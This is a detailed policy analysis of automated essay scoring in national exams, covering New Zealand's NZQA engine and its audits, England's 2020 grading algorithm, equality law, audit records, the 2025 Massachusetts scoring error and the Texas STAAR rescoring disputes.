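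Continuous writing is much harder. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) cites a specialised Arabic system that misreads 0.8% of words. That is a good rate, but it would still mean about two wrong words in a 250-word essay. Whether they matter depends on the mark scheme. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026) proposes a useful measure, the share of reading errors that lead to a wrong mark. An exam authority should calculate it separately for candidates with poor handwriting, some of whom write that way because of a disability.

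Because New Zealand sends only typed scripts to the engine, students who type and students who write by hand have different markers. If the engine's average shortfall of 0.29 marks per piece held for all scripts, a student who typed would lose nearly 0.6 marks out of 32 compared with an equally good student who wrote by hand. The student who wrote by hand might wait longer for her result. Some candidates can't choose to type because their schools lack devices or a reliable connection. The authority should correct the engine's average error before applying one cut score to both groups.

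Training data is scarce for exams in smaller languages. To retrain its engine after September 2025, NZQA selected 5,899 responses to the first writing task and 6,088 to the second. An exam with 300 candidates a year would need decades to collect as many. NZQA uses text scoring only for the English writing assessment, so students who take Te Reo Matatini, the literacy assessment in te reo Māori, don't benefit from its speed.

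A general language model needs no such collection, but its knowledge of a small language may be uneven. Estonian has about 900,000 native speakers, and Karjus and colleagues found few capable open models for it. They also tried commercial models on essays by 15- and 16-year-olds, marked out of 27. Gemini 1.5 Pro's marks were 3.7 points below the human average, and GPT-4.1's were 1.7 above. Newer models may differ less. But an authority that offers the same qualification in two languages would have to show that the engine marks equally severely in both, and separate agreement statistics for each language can't show this. Bilingual examiners would have to judge scripts from both versions against the same standard.

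### England's 2020 grading algorithm

A rule can treat groups unequally even if it contains no information about them. The best-known example in exams is the formula England used to predict grades in 2020. Like the International Baccalaureate's formula that year, it worked without exam scripts, so it wasn't a scoring engine, but its designers faced the same question about fairness.

The government cancelled that summer's exams in March because of the pandemic. Ofqual asked schools to send the grade that each student would most likely have achieved and to rank the students in each subject. As Ofqual expected, the grades were too generous. At A level, the exams that decide university places, teachers' grades would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%.

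Ofqual therefore set most of them aside. For each subject in each school, it predicted what share of students should get each grade:

*P* = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

*C* is the share of the school's students who got that grade in recent years. *q* is the share that national patterns would predict for this year's class from its earlier exam results, and *p* is the same prediction for the school's past classes. *r* is the share of this year's students whose earlier results were on record. If 10% of past students got an A, *q* is 14%, *p* is 12% and *r* is 0.9, then 11.8% of this year's class should get an A. In a class of 50 that is about six students, and the top six in the school's ranking got the A grades. A final step adjusted the results to keep national standards close to those of earlier years.

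A student's grade depended on her place in the ranking and on how other students at her school had done. If nobody there had got an A* in her subject for several years, and her class was similar to earlier ones, she was unlikely to get one even if she was outstanding.

Statistics like these are unreliable for small classes, so Ofqual treated those classes differently. It averaged the size of that year's entry and past entries. If the average was five or fewer, students kept their teachers' grades. If it was between five and 15, Ofqual blended teachers' grades with the formula, and above that it used the formula alone. This was statistically sensible, but teachers' grades were generous on average, so students in small classes gained from keeping them, and private schools had more small classes than large state colleges did.

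When A-level results came out on 13 August, 39.1% of grades were lower than the teachers had proposed and 2.2% were higher. Most of the reductions were by a single grade, but about 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more. The formula had no term for type of school, but the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools compared with 2019, by 2 points at state comprehensives, and by only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

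Ofqual had checked for unequal effects. Between the teachers' grades and the final ones, the share of students with at least a C fell by about 10.4 percentage points among poorer students and about 8.3 among better-off students. Ofqual argued that teachers had been more generous to poorer students and that the final gaps were similar to those in previous years. This was a serious argument and may well have been right about averages, but it did not address the case of a strong student at a school with weak past results, who got a lower grade than an equally strong student elsewhere.

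Scotland dropped a similar method on 11 August. On 17 August, after protests and thousands of lost university offers, England's government and Ofqual gave students their teachers' grades, or the calculated grade where it was higher. This reversed the downgrades but made results much more generous, and left some university courses with more qualified applicants than places.

A scoring engine that is given only the candidate's answer can't use school history, but it can repeat the mistake over small classes, in which a reasonable technical rule happened to favour one group. For example, NZQA's system includes a rule about word counts, which could affect second-language writers differently because they may write less in the time available. An authority should compare groups under all the rules, including those that decide who gets a human marker.

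### What equality law requires

In Great Britain, the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty covers characteristics such as race, sex, disability and religion. It applies to Ofqual, and to a private exam board when it carries out a public function. It requires the body to consider the effects properly before it decides, but doesn't require a particular result.

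In August 2020, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty by using facial recognition software without checking whether it was biased by race or sex. The supplier would not disclose its training data, for commercial reasons. The court did not find that the software was biased, but it held that the police had to satisfy themselves that it was not, either directly or through independent checks. An exam authority in the same position could not defend itself by citing its vendor's assurances.

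Two other parts of the Act are stricter because they cover outcomes as well as process. An exam board must not apply a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage unless the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Faster results are probably a legitimate aim. Whether using an engine is proportionate would depend on the size of the disadvantage and how easily the board could have reduced it. Exam boards must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled candidates, which could mean a human marker for someone whose scripts the engine handles badly.

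New Zealand has no general duty quite like Britain's. Its Bill of Rights Act 1990 gives everyone freedom from discrimination on the grounds listed in the Human Rights Act 1993, which include race, ethnic origin, sex and disability. The Bill of Rights Act binds NZQA as a public body. The right covers unequal effects as well as unequal treatment, and a government body can limit it only if the limit is demonstrably justified. A complaint would normally come after the harm, whereas the British duty applies at the planning stage.

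Neither country's list of legally protected groups includes people in poverty. The largest gap in New Zealand's figures is between schools with more and fewer socioeconomic barriers, and the law therefore offers the weakest protection against it, except where it overlaps with ethnicity. An authority that compares results only for the groups named in law would miss this gap.

### Setting the limit before use

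Neither New Zealand review names a limit that NZQA had set in advance. Dong and colleagues describe the differences in May 2025 as consistently below 0.1, but one was 0.108. For May 2026, Dong and Darr give the limit as 0.06 in one place and 0.05 in another, and the largest difference was 0.055. These slips are minor, but they show how easily a description of the results can replace a standard. It is hard to imagine anyone halting a national exam over the size of a gap if no limit had been written down.

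The usual measure is the standardised mean difference, which is the machine's average minus the human average for a group, divided by the standard deviation. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) mentions it as a common fairness check, alongside QWK for each group. In 2012, researchers at the American testing company ETS published a rule of thumb that flags any group for which the difference exceeds 0.10 in either direction. In May 2026, the difference for New Zealand's engine was −0.12 across all the human-marked pieces, so however those students were divided, at least one group must have had a difference about that large. Most of that difference comes from the engine's general severity, but under the rule NZQA would still have had to correct it or explain why not.

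A better limit for a pass-or-fail exam would be based on results. The authority could decide, for instance, not to use the engine if it raises the rate of wrong fails, as judged by senior examiners, in any group by more than one percentage point compared with ordinary human marking. That figure is a choice about acceptable harm, so the authority should publish and defend it. It should also consult the groups most likely to lose out.

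A fixed limit could block an engine that is fairer than the people it replaces. Comparing the engine with ordinary human marking, and judging both against the senior examiners' marks, would remove most of this risk. Small groups are a harder problem. Dong and Darr suggest a random sample of up to 1,000 scripts. A sample of 1,000 would include about 176 from Pacific students, if they made up the same share as in May 2026. With a standard deviation of 1.7 marks for the difference between human and machine totals, the margin of error for the Pacific gap would be nearly 0.3 marks out of 32. That is too wide to confirm or rule out most of the differences in New Zealand's figures. NZQA would have to sample more heavily from smaller groups, or combine several sittings. For the smallest groups, such as blind candidates, no sample will be large enough, and it would be safer to have people mark all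 their scripts.

The authority also has to decide beforehand what happens when an engine exceeds the limit. It shouldn't add marks for the group the engine disadvantaged. Two identical answers would then get different marks because of who wrote them, and in Britain that would probably be direct discrimination. It can retrain the engine on more scripts from that group, or have people mark all candidates' scripts within a wider range around the cut score. If neither brings the gap within the limit in time, people have to mark the whole sitting.

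## Records that let an outsider reconstruct a mark

An examination authority can investigate a doubtful mark, or defend a sound one, only if it knows how the mark came about. If it discovers that its engine marked one question or one group of candidates too harshly, it also has to find everyone whose result depended on those marks. The records that make this possible, its audit trail, should let someone outside the authority follow a mark from the candidate's answer to the released result.

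### Tracing, repeating and explaining a mark

An authority can have any one of traceability, reproducibility and explainability without the other two. Traceability means knowing how a mark was produced, including the text the engine received, the engine that scored it and any person who changed the score. Reproducibility means being able to get the same mark again from the same response. Explainability means being able to say why the response earned that mark rather than a higher or lower one.

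An authority might score essays with a commercial language model and log every text, instruction, model name and time. If the supplier then withdraws the model, an auditor can still follow each step that led to a candidate's mark of 2, but can't repeat the scoring, and nobody can explain why the model produced that mark.

Suppose the authority has a neural network that gives a certain essay 2.73 every time, but the authority keeps no log. An auditor can run the essay through the network and get 2.73, but she can't tell whether the candidate's released mark of 3 came from this network, an earlier version or a human marker. Nobody can explain why the network gives the essay 2.73 either.

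A marker working on paper might write "errors slow the reader down" beside a 2 and forget to sign the script. The authority then has the reason for the mark but doesn't know who gave it or whether it was final. Another marker might also give the same essay a 3.

Explanations are the hardest of these to get from modern engines, and NZQA has dropped the tool it was building to provide them. Traceability only requires careful record-keeping. Reproducibility should also be achievable if the authority owns the engine and freezes it for the sitting.

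### What to record for one response

The table gives a minimal record, with invented entries, for one piece of writing. The engine and a human marker each gave the candidate's other piece 12 marks out of 16, and the cut score is 24 out of 32.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Response | Candidate 40718, week 2, second piece |
| Original text | 268 words, submitted on 14 May at 10:52 |
| Cleaned text | 268 words, after cleaning script 1.3 took out formatting codes |
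| Model version | Long-text model 4.2 |
| Settings | Round each mark before adding; round halves to the nearest even number |
| Raw marks | Accuracy 2.50, content 2.91, language 2.84, structure 3.02 |
| Rounded marks | 2, 3, 3, 3 |
| Flags | None for relevance or safety; near the expected cut score |
| Human marks | Marker 17, blind, 29 May: 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Override | Accuracy raised from 2 to 3 |
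| Approvals | Model: four named people, 8 May; results: one named official, 12 June |

An auditor would first compare the two texts, then run the cleaned text through model 4.2, expecting 2.50 for accuracy. Rounding to the nearest even number gives 2, so the engine's total for both pieces is 23, one mark short of a pass. Marker 17 read the script because it was near the expected cut score. The marker gave it a 3 for accuracy, which replaced the engine's mark, and the candidate passed with 24.

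If the authority had rounded halves up, the engine's own total would have been 24. If nobody had read the script, this candidate would have passed or failed on the rounding rule alone. An auditor who had only the final mark of 3 couldn't tell whether it came from the rounding rule or from marker 17.

On a scale from 0 to 4, the two rounding rules disagree only at 0.5 and 2.5, since both turn 1.5 into 2 and 3.5 into 4. But 2.5 is the boundary between "weak" and "sufficient" in New Zealand's mark scheme, and many scripts score close to it. Dong and colleagues report that in May 2025 the in-house model's median accuracy score on one task was exactly 2.50. If its scores were roughly normally distributed, about 0.7% of them would have been 2.50, or nearly 60 of the 8,258 essays compared. The reviewers advised NZQA to apply one rounding rule consistently. Neither their report nor the later one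 by Dong and Darr identifies the rule used for the live results.

The record needs to include the engine's full, unrounded output and the exact order of the steps, because both can affect the mark. An engine might calculate 2.496, store it as 2.50 and then round it up to 3, although 2.496 itself rounds to 2. The order of rounding and adding has a much larger effect. Eight raw marks of 2.45 add up to 19.6, but rounding each one first gives a total of only 16.

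Even a frozen model may not reproduce its marks exactly. Different processors can add the same numbers in a different order and get answers that differ in the last decimal places, which could move a mark across a boundary such as 2.5. The authority should record the software and hardware it used, and decide in advance how large a difference it will accept as the same result.

Equal word counts before and after cleaning show that no text was cut off, but not that every word is the same. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text, changes if even one character does. Either check would have caught the six essays from May 2025 that lost part of their text before the in-house model scored them. NZQA said it was confident its new screening would identify any future problems with essay text. That is a weaker safeguard, because a language model checking whether an essay is on topic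 could easily pass one with half its text missing.

The screening needs its own record, including the instructions and the name of the model that answered. In 2025, ClearPoint found that NZQA's pipeline switched to another language model whenever a request failed, so different models could have screened different candidates' responses.

Manual steps are the easiest to leave out of the record. According to ClearPoint's first review, staff had to correct the status of some assessments before scoring and transfer low-confidence flags by hand because the systems couldn't pass them on. If someone missed a flag, a script that needed a human marker would not get one. An outsider could detect the mistake only if the records listed both the flags raised and the flags transferred.

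Keeping all these records conflicts with the duty to delete scripts that the authority no longer needs. Once the text is deleted, nobody can reproduce the mark, but the authority can still trace how it reached the result by keeping the script's fingerprint, the model version, the marks and the approvals. The EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but the appeal period may last longer, so the authority shouldn't use that minimum as the deletion date.

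### What ClearPoint found in New Zealand

ClearPoint first examined the in-house engine in September and October 2025, while it was still running behind the vendor's. NZQA had no documented procedures for tracking model versions, managing changes or going back to an earlier version. Staff kept test results in several places. They had adapted some of the engine from an entry in a competition on Kaggle, a website for data scientists, but had barely documented which entry it was or how much they had changed. ClearPoint listed 21 types of document at the end of its review and rated 14 of them as critical to have before live use.

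In the second review, in August 2026, ClearPoint judged that NZQA had dealt with seven of the nine earlier recommendations and was still working on the other two, which concerned operating procedures and fairness monitoring. NZQA now has a model registry, a database that holds each model version's history and test results. When a new version arrives, the registry notifies four approvers, who test it by hand. It records their approvals as the version moves through three test stages and into live use.

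Storing test results with each version of the engine is good practice because retraining creates a different engine, and evidence about the old one may not apply. When ACT, the American testing company, replaced the engine for its writing test, it repeated the validation studies it had carried out on the old one (ACT, 2026).

NZQA also has a rollback procedure. If a retrained model performs poorly, staff discard it and keep the previous one. But they cannot run a scoring job with an earlier version, so nobody can reproduce a model's marks once it has been replaced. NZQA holds two sittings a year and intends to retrain before each, so a student's mark may be reproducible for only about six months.

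New Zealand's live system is therefore traceable but not reproducible. Reproducibility may be fairly easy to add, because the registry keeps a history of old versions. ClearPoint recommended a tool that could repeat a past run with a chosen version and log who ran it.

The names of scoring runs are also a problem because they contain only a date and a sequence number, for example "2026-06-03-02". NZQA uses different models for the shorter and longer pieces, and different questions in each week of a sitting, but the name doesn't show which were used. Staff may remember what the second run on 3 June was for, but an auditor two years later won't know. Adding the sitting, model and version to the name, as the review suggests, would take almost no effort.

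The review also confirms that NZQA has not documented how large a difference between groups must be to cause concern, who is responsible, or what happens next. An auditor can therefore check whether NZQA compared the groups, but not whether any difference it found was small enough to accept.

NZQA may also still lack proof of which saved version of a response is the student's final one, a particular worry when someone reopens an assessment after the student has submitted it. The 2026 review marks ClearPoint's earlier recommendation on this as addressed, citing the documented cleaning process and a successful live run, but doesn't mention the missing information. It also recommends that the testing provider deliver responses "requiring no reassembly", which suggests that NZQA was still reassembling them.

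ClearPoint reviewed the design of the platform, NZQA's response to the earlier recommendations and the scope for expansion. It did not check accuracy, equity or bias, and it did not assess security or privacy. It cited NZQA's security and privacy documents as evidence that NZQA had acted on its advice, but did not validate them. ClearPoint also assumed that everything NZQA told it was true and complete, and only NZQA may rely on its conclusions. These terms are normal for a consultancy, but they mean that a student, parent or school can't treat the review's praise as a guarantee.

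### Statistical, technical and legal audits

No single audit is likely to cover everything that could go wrong with a mark, because the questions need different evidence and different skills.

| Audit | Main question | Typical evidence | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Do the machine's marks match good human marks, overall and in each group? | Human and machine marks for the same scripts | An incomplete text or wrong model version that still gives plausible marks |
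| Technical | Did the right model score the right text, and would staff notice a failure? | Code, logs and approvals | An inaccurate or biased model that runs without a fault |
| Legal | Was the authority allowed to do this, and did it respect candidates' rights? | Statutes, contracts, privacy notices and impact assessments | Wrong marks from a lawful system |

Dong and Darr carried out a statistical audit, and ClearPoint carried out a technical one. NZQA's page on AI marking does not link to a legal audit. A Norwegian regulator questioned the International Baccalaureate in 2020, after the results were out, and this is the closest example of a legal audit in this field.

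Separate audits can leave gaps between them. In their first review, Dong and colleagues excluded the design and implementation of the marking system, while ClearPoint referred its readers to Dong and colleagues for the authoritative statistics. Neither team describes following individual students' work from the keyboard to the released result. An auditor could do this with a fairly small random sample. If she traced 59 results and found every record complete, she could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all results had incomplete records. She would need to trace about 300 to be equally confident that fewer than 1% did.

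An audit should be reproducible too, because two analyses of the same engine can differ enough to change how good it looks. For the May 2025 sitting, ClearPoint calculated a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.81 to 0.87 for each element of the writing, with an average of about 0.85. Dong and colleagues reported an average of 0.717 for the same model and sitting.

Blank responses probably explain most of the difference. Dong's team excluded essays with no text and merged marks of 0 and 1, and their data set had 1,220 fewer responses than the other. If those 1,220 were blanks that both the engine and the human markers gave 0, including them would raise QWK from 0.72 to about 0.82, because they add easy agreements at the bottom of the scale. Both figures could therefore be correct. ClearPoint warned that NZQA had not settled how to treat zeros and low-confidence scores. But in an appendix to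 its report, it also lists much higher figures, 0.92 and 0.93, for three of the elements, without reconciling them with its own calculation.

### Who counts as independent

NZQA commissioned both firms, agreed what they would examine, supplied the evidence and added its own comments to the published reports. It also saw ClearPoint's draft on 6 August 2026 and had until late that month to respond and send more documents. The final ratings reflect what NZQA sent.

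Much of this is unavoidable. NZQA holds the scripts and the code, so an auditor has to rely on the evidence it supplies. Letting an organisation read a draft allows it to correct mistakes, and it would have been unfair to criticise NZQA for lacking a document it had only forgotten to send. NZQA also published unfavourable findings, including the lack of fairness thresholds.

Outsiders can't see what changed between the draft and the final version. The list of sources shows that NZQA's in-house fairness analysis reached the reviewers only during the follow-up, but not whether they had rated fairness monitoring lower before then. A table of the changes, with the reason for each, would let outsiders answer such questions without exposing any student's data.

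A reviewer's independence therefore depends on who chooses the questions, picks the scripts and decides whether to publish, as well as on being a separate organisation. NZQA controlled the first two for its statistical reviews, since the reviewers worked on scripts it had selected for human marking. Letting the reviewers draw their own random sample would probably do more for independence than hiring another firm in their place on the same terms.

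A stronger arrangement would have a regulator or public auditor appoint the reviewers and set the scope of the review, while the exam authority pays for it. England already has a regulator that could do this. In New Zealand, the government would have to give the job to a body outside NZQA. The cost would be hard to justify for a routine retraining, but much easier to justify before a scoring engine's first live sitting or after a serious error.

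Publishing detailed tables also helps, whoever appoints the auditor. Readers can spot the apparent copying error in the August review's figures on school disadvantage only because Dong and Darr reported the size of every group.

### The Massachusetts scoring error of 2025

Massachusetts uses software to score essays in its state tests, the MCAS, and in 2025 it had a failure that its own checks apparently missed. The state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE) runs the tests. According to its *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, software gives essays in grades 3 to 8 their first score, and people read 10% of them as a check. In grade 10, a person and the software both score every essay.

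In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some preliminary scores didn't fit the essays and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, looked at three of the essays. One score seemed to be wrong by one point and another by two. The third essay had scored 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

The state then found many more incorrectly scored essays. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) gives DESE's figures of about 1,400 essays out of 750,000, or fewer than one in 500, across 145 districts. The article also says one or two students per district were affected on average, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district. The lower figure may describe a typical small district, or each school.

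DESE blamed a temporary "technical issue" and did not tell Boston.com what had failed. The software might have received incomplete essays, or someone might have loaded the wrong model. These faults would need different fixes, and without knowing the cause, an outsider can't judge whether the state found every affected essay or whether the error could happen again. The testing contractor investigated and rescored the essays, and DESE had the score distributions in randomly selected batches rechecked. It said the problem was resolved in early August, before families normally receive their full reports in the autumn.

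Showing schools preliminary results therefore worked, though partly because Lowell acted early. Boston.com places the teacher's report within the official period for raising discrepancies, but DESE's schedule sets that period at 6 to 11 August and rules out later reports. In its training slides, the contractor, Cognia (2025), told districts to hold potential discrepancies until that period. The slides' examples are administrative, such as a wrong student number, but a cautious district might also have waited three weeks to report a wrong essay score.

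The routine human reading of 10% of essays should have caught the error. If the 1,400 affected essays were all from grades 3 to 8 and people read a random tenth, they would have read about 140 of them, and the chance of reading none of them would have been practically zero.

Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% might not be enough for high-stakes results. Checking more would certainly correct more individual scores, but 140 wrong scores were already enough to reveal a fault, provided somebody looked at the gaps on individual essays and not only at the average. People and software probably disagreed by a point on many thousands of the 75,000 checked essays, so another 140 disagreements would hardly change the agreement rate, but a six-point difference on a single essay would stand out. An authority should investigate every gap that large as soon as it appears, and search for other essays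 from the same run.

An automatic check might have flagged the Lowell essay without a human reader. Before releasing any scores, the contractor could list every essay of more than, say, 50 words that scored 0, and have someone read them. DESE already sends essays that the software can't score to a person, but that safeguard works only if the software reports a failure. If it records a 0 instead, the failure looks like a very weak essay.

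## Explaining, appealing and correcting a mark

A candidate who is unhappy with a mark may want to know why she got it, or want somebody to mark her answer again. If a fault affected thousands of scripts, the examination authority also needs to correct hers, even if she never complains. An authority can do one of these things well and the others badly.

### The right to an explanation

The main European authority on explanations is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad risk in an automated assessment. When she asked how the agency had scored her, it said it had given certain data about her equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the assessment the phone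 company had used. It refused to say more, citing trade secrets.

The Court held that someone subject to a solely automated decision has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be clear enough for her to contest the decision, however complex the system is. A formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow either. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

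In an exam, the data are mainly the candidate's own writing. A comparable explanation of an essay mark would contain:

- the text that the engine scored
- the mark for each element, with the published description of that mark
- whether a person read the script
- the cut score
- what change in the writing would have changed the result

The last item takes the most work, but an authority can find it by experiment. Suppose a candidate has 24 marks, the cut score is 25, and the engine scored her letter 2.38 for accuracy, which rounds to 2. Staff correct eight badly punctuated sentences in a copy of the letter and rescore it with the same version of the engine. If accuracy rises to 2.61, which rounds to 3, and nothing else changes, the authority can truthfully tell her that she would have passed with those sentences corrected. If adding 40 words of padding would also have earned her the extra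 mark, the engine has a fault, and an honest explanation would have to mention the padding too.

This right covers only decisions that software makes alone. If New Zealand's system ran in the EU, students whose scripts nobody read could demand such an explanation, but those whose scripts a person had marked probably could not. Article 86 of the AI Act is broader and entitles people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, even if a person made the final decision. Because this entitlement depends on the high-risk classification, it probably won't help exam candidates before December 2027.

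### Why New Zealand gives no individual explanations

In 2025, NZQA's in-house system included an "LLM Explainer", which NZQA later dropped. ClearPoint reports that NZQA had classed AI marking as medium-risk and found "no business requirement" to explain marks to individual students. NZQA instead relies on its website, which gives an overview of the system and describes how the model applies the assessment schedule.

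The best argument for dropping the tool is that its explanations might have been untrue. NZQA's scoring model gives a mark without reasons, so a separate language model would presumably have had to read the essay and its mark and write a justification. Such a model can persuasively justify a 2 by citing distracting errors, and it may justify a 3 for the same essay just as persuasively by citing clear communication. An authority could check for this by attaching false marks to old essays. If the language model justifies every mark, its explanations are no evidence of how the scoring model reached the real ones, and they would fail the Court's test of describing what was "actually applied".

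Human examiners seldom write out their reasons for each candidate either, and a student who fails can resit. Sending out unchecked explanations could also do harm, because if one is wrong, a student might spend months working on the wrong weakness.

The argument against NZQA's decision starts with the risk rating, because the EU classes the same use as high-risk and, from 2028, a wrong fail could prevent a school leaver from getting her certificate. She can't learn from general information on a website whether anyone read her writing, or whether she missed the pass by one mark or ten. She needs to know this more than most exam candidates do, because the ordinary review process excludes this test and she has to persuade her school to query the result.

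I think NZQA was right to drop the tool but wrong to conclude that students need no individual explanation. NZQA holds the marks for each element, the cut score and a record of which scripts people marked. It could add these to the feedback report that failing students already get, without generating any text. An examiner could write reasons for the smaller number of students who asked for them.

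### Who should re-mark, and who should pay

England's chief regulator, Bauckham, told a parliamentary committee in January 2026 that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got a particular mark. He warned that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to administer if AI had been the primary marker, according to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026).

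The test for reviewing GCSE and A-level marks in England is likely to cause difficulty when AI does the marking. Reviewers change a mark only if it contains an error, such as an unreasonable use of academic judgement, so a defensible mark stands even if the reviewer would have given a different one. That rule depends on someone having exercised judgement. If AI gave the mark and nobody read the answer, there is no academic judgement to defer to, and the candidate should get a full re-mark.

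A trained examiner who has not marked the script before should do the re-mark. Running the engine again would not provide a fresh judgement, because it will normally give the same mark. If a human marker has already overruled the engine, the re-mark should go to someone more senior. Like a check-marker, the reviewer should record her own mark before she sees the machine's. Mixing appealed scripts with ordinary ones would also help, because a reviewer who knows that every script comes from a disappointed candidate may become too generous or start defending the system.

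Without fees, candidates could overwhelm examiners by appealing every disappointing result. But when only a machine has marked a script, a candidate who pays to appeal is paying for the first human reading. Under the GDPR, people who use their right to human intervention in an automated decision normally don't have to pay. Even where the law allows a fee, refunding it after a successful appeal doesn't help a family that can't risk losing the money. A fairer rule would make the first human reading free and charge only for a further review.

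### The Texas appeals

Texas has faced these problems in scoring millions of written answers a year. Its STAAR tests run from third grade, when children are eight or nine, into high school. They largely determine the A to F ratings of schools and districts, and high-school students commonly use them to meet a graduation requirement.

In 2023 Texas redesigned its tests to include six to seven times as many written answers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers that year but expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, because software would do most of the scoring. The state estimated that this would save $15 million to $20 million a year.

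The software began live scoring in December 2023. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that the software scores every English-language response first. People then rescore at least 25% of them, including those the software flags as unusual or scores with low confidence, and their scores replace the machine's. People score all the Spanish-language tests. For 2024, the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025) gives the split as 75% by machine and 25% by people, across about 15.8 million written answers.

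#### The zeros

The first results contained far more zeros than before. Dallas Express, a weaker source than the others, reported that eight in ten written responses on that autumn's English II exam scored zero. The state explained that most students who take the test in December are retaking it after a low score. It also said that the new criteria give zero to answers without coherent structure or evidence, whereas only blank answers scored zero before the redesign.

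The first explanation doesn't fit Lewisville, a district where some students sit the test for the first time in December. Its superintendent told The Texas Tribune that zeros had risen drastically there too, and that she couldn't tell whether the question or the software was responsible. The new criteria could still account for the rise. ESC Region 13, a regional support centre for schools, maintained in *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* that the zeros were correct because students had written off topic or hadn't answered the question. But the state's process sends responses that look off topic to human scorers. If the centre is right, people must have given or confirmed many of the zeros, and the state could have settled much of the argument by publishing how many.

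The Texas Education Agency's *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024) invited district testing coordinators to make an appointment to read the answers that had scored zero. Citing test security, it said that during the appointment they could not ask about scoring, have the criteria explained or request a rescore.

#### What rescoring found

A parent or district can ask for a person to rescore a response. The fee is $50. The state waives it if the score goes up and never lowers a score on review. The 2026 figures below come from Menchaca's *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (2026), and the others come from the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025).

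| | Submitted for rescoring | Share that went up |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | Over 4,600 answers | 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 tests | 35% |
| Alpine, a district of about 900 students, 2025 | 79 tests | 37% |
| All of Texas, 2025, with reviews unfinished | About 21,600 tests | 28% |
| All of Texas, spring 2026 | 64,489 requests | About 21% |

Menchaca gives only 2,758 requests for the whole state in spring 2024, fewer than the number of answers Dallas alone says it submitted that year. This may be because one request covers several answers, or because Dallas counted other subjects or sittings.

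At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, rescoring raised the marks on 22 of 59 tests and moved seven students from a fail to a pass. Some of them avoided a remedial English class, and one could stay in the basketball team's training period. At $50 for each test whose score did not change, the fees for the other 37 would have come to $1,850. The principal doubted that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, would have risked the fee, so his students depended on the district to pay.

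Some districts pay a lot for re-marking. On the same terms, Dallas would have owed about $176,000 for 2025. Arlington paid more than $170,000 for people to re-mark 4,300 tests, and six of its schools rose by a letter grade, according to CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*. The education commissioner acknowledged errors in processing some of the scores. A district that lacks the money, or whose superintendent is unwilling to risk it, may get a lower rating for work of the same quality.

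#### Was the machine to blame?

The state told Alpine's superintendent that the changes reflected the normal variability of marking, not automated scoring in particular. The 2026 figures give this some support. Computers had given 58% of the scores that later went up, and people 42%. If computers still gave about three-quarters of all scores, human scores were more than twice as likely to be corrected. This doesn't show that the software marks better, because people score the unusual and borderline responses, and nobody has published how many requests concerned each kind of score.

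The state's other defence is weaker because it counts every answer that nobody asked to have rescored as if it were scored correctly. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports the state's point that scores changed on under 0.5% of written answers on the reading tests, out of more than 3.2 million students tested.

Thirty-three districts took the argument to court in 2024 to stop the state from publishing school ratings based on that year's tests. They lost in July 2025. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals found that they had offered only school administrators' concerns, while the state had presented testing experts. The court added that a rescore can show that a person and the software disagree, but not necessarily which is right.

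Over thousands of answers, rescoring can show whether the software tends to mark too low, but only if someone records the lower marks as well as the higher ones. If two equally good markers disagree on 40% of answers, with the second mark higher in half of those cases and lower in the other half, and only increases count, 20% of rescored answers will go up even though neither marker is biased. The Texas rate of 21% in 2026 could therefore reflect ordinary disagreement, or districts may have been good at picking out doubtful scores. The state could find out which by keeping the second mark for research even when it is lower and doesn't count.

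Ordinary disagreement explains the 2025 third-grade results much less well. Scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted for rescoring across the state. In Dallas, they rose on 85% of roughly 450 tests, and in nearly 40% of cases the increase was four points or more on a ten-point scale.

One judge on the appeals court would have let the districts seek more data before the case ended. The majority thought this would mean searching through millions of answers in the hope of finding evidence. The districts needed expert evidence to continue, but an expert would have needed data that the state held.

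#### Where Texas stands in 2026

A Texas bill to ban AI scoring died in September 2025, according to BillTrack50's *TX HB148* (2025), and software still gives most written answers their first score. Another Texas bill proposed telling parents when a machine had scored an answer and giving a free human rescore to students who failed.

The governor signed House Bill 8, which brings in a new testing system in the 2027–28 school year and requires people to rescore certain reading tests without waiting for a request. The Texas Education Agency (2026) told districts that the state had started early, and that since December 2025 people have rescored the longer written answers of students within one point of the next performance level. This is fairer than relying on appeals, since it doesn't depend on a parent's confidence or a district's budget. But a child whose essay scored four points too low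 may be well outside that range, and someone would still have to request a rescore for her.

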